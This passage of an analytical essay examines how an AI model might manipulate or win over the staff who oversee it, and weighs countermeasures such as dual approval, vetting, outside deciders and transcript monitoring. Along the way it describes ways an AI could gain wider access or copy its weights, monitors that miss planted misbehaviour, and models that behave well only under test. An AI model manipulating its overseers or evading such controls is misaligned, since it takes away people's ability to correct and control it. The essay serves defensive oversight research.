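The second employee should work outside the team that benefits from the request and record her decision before discussing it with anyone. Any refusal should be final unless new evidence appears. Under those conditions, dual handling should work well against private gain, because two people would have to accept a bribe or favour. It helps against attachment to the model if the second employee doesn't share that attachment, and against dependence on the model if her own results don't rely on it.

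Having a second person approve requests takes time. If a model made 200 requests a day and each took ten minutes to check, the second approver would have more than 33 hours of work every day. A company would have to reserve the rule for requests that widen the model's access or weaken its monitoring. There is moderate evidence that the rule, limited in this way, reduces the risk when the second approver is independent, and good reason to doubt that it would with a close teammate.

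### Vetting

More elaborate vetting would probably add little. An overseer's relationship with a model usually begins after she is hired, and PERSEREC found that very few American spies had sought access in order to spy. Later checks can also fail, as Smith's reinvestigations did. The National Research Council's polygraph figures show that a sensitive test would flag many loyal people.

Basic identity and background checks are still worth doing, and AI companies have not always done them well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with hostile intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors attacking its models to find weaknesses. Such a person would not need an AI to win them over. Contractors who test or monitor a model should therefore go through the same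 checks as employees.

An AI company could also limit the harm an overseer can do once the AI has won her over, without having to identify her. Martin and Mercer describe how employees accumulate access over the years because nobody cancels their old permissions when they change jobs. AI systems accumulate access too, and a model might persuade a manager to give it more by claiming that it can't finish a task otherwise. A yearly review that cancels unused permissions for both employees and AI systems would cost the company little and wouldn't intrude on anyone's private life.

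Vetting works mainly against overseers who might help the AI for private gain, because it can reveal their debts and outside interests. There is fairly strong evidence that it can't do much to prevent overseers from coming to care about the AI or depend on it.

### Five other measures

The historical cases suggest several measures that are simpler than moving people around or screening them.

**One countermeasure is to keep complete records and have them read by people who never talk to the AI.** Leung's file contained almost none of the warnings about her, because colleagues had filed them elsewhere. An AI company can log everything automatically, but someone can still switch a safeguard off. The Next Web reports that at Anthropic, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking of harmful biological content in contractors' chats and kept flagged chats out of the review system.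 The company had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. Staff read a sample and found no clearly concerning misuse.

People who review an overseer's conversations with a model may not be able to judge the model's claims from the transcript alone. In a preliminary test by Levy and colleagues, AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions when they could see the source documents, but failed without them. Reviewers should therefore also have the test results and system logs behind the model's claims.

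Software can help with the volume of conversations. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study with simulated and human participants, examines a design in which a third-party AI watches a conversation for attempts to persuade the user towards a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a monitoring system for its internal AI agents that sends a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. When staff planted five transcripts of misbehaviour in a day's traffic, the second stage of filtering forwarded four of them. That is encouraging, but the test was not designed to detect an overseer who was growing lenient. A human reviewer should also read a small random sample of each overseer's conversations, whether or not the software flags them.

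The overseer who talks to the model could describe a request and supply the evidence, while someone with no history with the model decides on it. A joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department intervened more often than the FBI did when it reviewed its own sources, although the two reviews covered different files.

The drawback is that the decider may not understand what she is approving. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), effective overseers need to know enough about a system to understand the consequences of stepping in. A company could give the decider a technical adviser from another team and let her send the overseer written questions. She would have to check the answers against the logs, because an overseer who has grown attached to a model may mislead her without meaning to.

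**Star staff should get no waivers.** Smith and Connolly were among the FBI's most valued handlers, which gave their managers a strong reason to leave them alone. The best researchers at an AI company will probably have the widest access and the strongest case for an exception, and it would also do the most damage if the AI won them over. Software can enforce some rules more consistently than a manager. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls that stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. But these controls are aimed at accidents, and somebody will always have the power to change them. If an emergency requires an exception, someone outside the team should grant it for a day, and the company should review it afterwards.

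**Someone other than the model's usual overseer should resolve doubts about it.** The FBI repeatedly let Smith answer the allegations against his own source. When a monitor flags a model's behaviour, the obvious person to ask will often be the overseer who works with the model most. She should give her explanation to an investigator who checks it, and she should not close the case herself.

**Safe reporting of attachment.** Smith believed the truth would end his career, and Mitchell started breaking rules before she was afraid of Matt. An overseer who notices that she feels protective towards a model should be able to say so and move to other work without losing pay or status. Nuclear weapons programmes already suspend people from sensitive duties without accusing them of disloyalty. But Lemoine told his managers what he believed, and he went outside the company after they rejected it. A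 reporting channel also needs someone who will seriously consider whether a complaint about an AI's treatment is justified. No experiment has measured how many overseers would use such a channel, and people who don't recognise their attachment can't report it.

### The measures compared

The table rates confidence that each measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. None of the ratings is based on a trial with people overseeing an AI. "High" means that the cases consistently show what happens without the measure and that the measure works in a simple way.

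| Measure | Helps most against | Most likely failure | Main cost | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Dependence on one's own past judgements | The overseer moves but keeps using the same model | Lost expertise | Use for people who vouch for a model | Moderate for dependence, low for caring |
| Dual handling | Private gain | Both people share a team, or rely on the model's summary | Staff time | Use for wider access, with an independent second person | Moderate |
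| Vetting | Private gain | The relationship starts after hiring | Privacy and false alarms | Keep to basic checks, including for contractors | Fairly high |
| Records read by outsiders | All three routes | Gaps in the logs, or nobody reads them | Reading time | Adopt | Moderate |
| Separate contact and decision | All three routes | The decider accepts the overseer's account | Slower, less expert decisions | Adopt first | Moderate to high |
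| No waivers | All three routes | Temporary exceptions become permanent | Occasional delay | Adopt | High |
| Doubts resolved by someone else | Caring and dependence | The investigator defers to the expert | Small | Adopt | High |
| Safe reporting of attachment | Caring | People don't notice or admit it | Paid reassignment | Adopt because it is cheap | Low |

### Twelve reviewers and one model

An invented example shows how much the details matter. One model works on twelve projects, each with a reviewer who talks to it daily and can approve its requests for wider access. In the first month, the model has a 0.1 percent chance of winning over each reviewer. This monthly chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further month they work together, reaching 1.2 percent in the twelfth. A reviewer who has been won over receives one request that she should refuse, and approves it.

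If the company has no rule, each reviewer has about a 7.5 percent chance of capture during the year. The model then has about a 61 percent chance of getting at least one improper approval.

Suppose the company now moves every reviewer to a different project each month, but the same model works on all the projects and keeps its memory, including its notes on each reviewer. The figure stays at 61 percent, although the staff list would show strict monthly rotation.

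Clearing the model's memory at every move helps, but the reviewers still remember the model. If half of the monthly rise in risk comes from the model's notes and half from the reviewers' growing trust, clearing the memory lowers the chance of an improper approval to about 42 percent. Removing the reviewers' half as well would lower it to about 13 percent, but the company would need twelve people a month, or 144 a year, who had never dealt with the model.

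In the last arrangement, the reviewers stay in place and the model keeps its memory, but the reviewers can no longer approve anything. They send each request, with the logs, to someone who has never talked to the model, and she decides from the written record. If she wrongly approves one in five of the improper requests sent by reviewers the model has won over, the chance of at least one improper approval is about 17 percent. She would have to approve almost 60 percent of those requests before this arrangement did worse than rotation with the memory cleared. Clearing the memory here as well would lower the 17 percent to about 10 percent.

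The written record also helps if the risk does not rise as assumed. If the same yearly risk were spread evenly over the months, neither kind of rotation would lower the 61 percent, but the outside decider would still reduce it to 17 percent.

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If one kind of argument fools her, it may fool her every time, so the company should use several deciders. The calculation also assumes that captured reviewers can only recommend requests, but they could also reveal how the monitoring works. Finally, it assumes that she reads the record. The company could check this by occasionally sending her fake requests that she ought to refuse, which would grant no real access, and counting how many she approves.

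### The proposals of Dassanayake and colleagues

In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote the most direct treatment of how an AI could target staff. They define a manipulation attack as an AI system using manipulative strategies to undermine safety guardrails so that it can pursue harmful goals its developers did not intend. The system does this by changing employees' decisions in ways that benefit the system and harm the employees or the company.

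This definition is narrower than capture. It excludes Lemoine's attachment to LaMDA and the campaign for GPT-4o, where no one has found a hidden goal. It would also exclude an overseer who stops checking a model because it is usually right.

They argued that researchers had neglected the threat. Work on AI persuasion had mostly considered people who misuse AI, while research on controlling untrustworthy AI had mostly considered attacks through computer code. Levy and colleagues still saw a gap in September 2026, noting that control schemes tend to treat human oversight as scarce but reliable. The claim of neglect is less true since the AISI incident and the experiments with AI wardens, but it still largely holds for trained staff.

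Dassanayake and colleagues propose training employees to recognise manipulation and respond to it. Staff should learn not to trust the system, to press it for evidence, and to report anything suspicious. They should keep compromising personal information away from it, tell the company if they are in financial difficulty, and discuss important decisions about the system's access with colleagues and superiors. Tiered access would limit what a model could gain by winning over any one employee.

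Tiered access is the most dependable of these proposals, because it works even if the training fails. The advice to discuss decisions is safer if colleagues write down their own answers first. Employees will disclose money problems only if they don't expect to be punished for it. Orchinik and Rand's test of a short warning suggests that a company could train staff to be wary without making them dismiss all of a model's output. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals themselves are untested.

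### What AI companies have said about their own staff

Anthropic already applies some of these ideas, according to its April risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A second employee must approve access to the model's weights, the files that contain the trained system. When something goes wrong, human researchers do most of the investigating, and they talk partly in person to make it harder for an AI to tamper with their messages. Anthropic had not evaluated how well such investigations catch a misaligned model.

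The company also relies on its employees' scepticism. They "do not blindly trust" the model's output because they know its common mistakes, such as overstating research results. This protection may weaken as models improve. Martin and Mercer warn that people are more likely to over-trust a system that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable.

A more serious gap is that the security standard for the weights covers most outside attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", but not sophisticated ones. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Their help would be the most valuable to a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. The second approval still applies to them, but the company does not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

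Anthropic listed six ways the model might cause serious harm. Winning over staff was not one of them, although the company's general description of the threat included manipulating an organisation's decisions. Anthropic argued that these six pathways, together with others that the same safeguards address, cover the vast majority of the risk. In an earlier report, it had named social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) as a possible contributor to several pathways. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the company's August risk report had three main headings: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Manipulation of staff had no heading of its own but could come under misalignment.

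Outside assessors have not filled the gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Levy and colleagues note that the report mentions gradual persuasion but doesn't explore it. Companies may have unpublished rules for their overseers. If so, an embedded evaluator could check whether staff follow them, as the Justice Department's auditors did at the FBI.

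### Objections to protecting staff

Some people at AI companies doubt that human judgement will remain reliable for long. One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" (Novara Media, *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to*, 2026). AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lends this some support. It summarises studies involving more than 80,000 participants and reports that AI already outdoes human experts in short text conversations.

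It is much less clear how well an AI could persuade an overseer. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance that someone at an AI company makes a decision that weakens control over AI. Their answers averaged about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed sharply. Estimates for an engineer approving flawed code, for example, ranged from under 5 points to over 30, and the lowest came from someone who expected automated monitors to catch the flaw anyway. The researchers also disagreed about whether emotional bonding would work. Eight guesses can't settle the question, and Levy and colleagues have not yet run the experiments they proposed with human participants.

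Training and warnings would probably fail early against a much stronger persuader, because they depend on the overseer resisting. Withholding passwords and setting approvals to expire should last longer, since an overseer can't reveal a password she doesn't have, and an expired approval stays expired however she feels about the model. Slower, shorter messages may also help, as they did in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. But somebody has to read what the system writes, and Dassanayake and colleagues concede that if a system could convince most people of anything in one conversation, any contact with it would be dangerous. They leave open whether any arrangement would make it safe to use. The measures here are for systems much less persuasive than that.

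A more practical worry is the loss of expertise. An overseer who has spent two years with a model may notice odd behaviour that a newcomer would miss. Frequent rotation can also be hard to staff, and the US nuclear regulator extended its inspectors' postings because it had trouble filling them. These are strong arguments against frequent rotation, but weaker ones against having an outsider decide on the model's requests, because the experienced overseer can stay with the model and keep reporting what she sees. She loses only the power to approve its requests, although some good researchers may resent that and leave.

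Developers can't yet show that a model would never try to manipulate anyone. If they could, they would need fewer defences against deliberate manipulation, so others may feel that the effort would be better spent on making AI trustworthy. Dassanayake and colleagues judge the current evidence for trustworthiness insufficient for highly capable models, partly because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Developers also need independent overseers to gather better evidence, and Lemoine's habit of asking LaMDA's permission put that at risk. Even a trustworthy model could have overseers who depend on it too much to report its faults.

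Most of these measures are cheap enough that they wouldn't seriously compete with technical research. The greater danger is that a company would give a model more access because it had adopted them. For example, requiring a second signature could leave the company no safer if it then approved riskier requests because two people had signed them. The company could guard against this by deciding how much access a model may have without assuming that untested staff measures will help.
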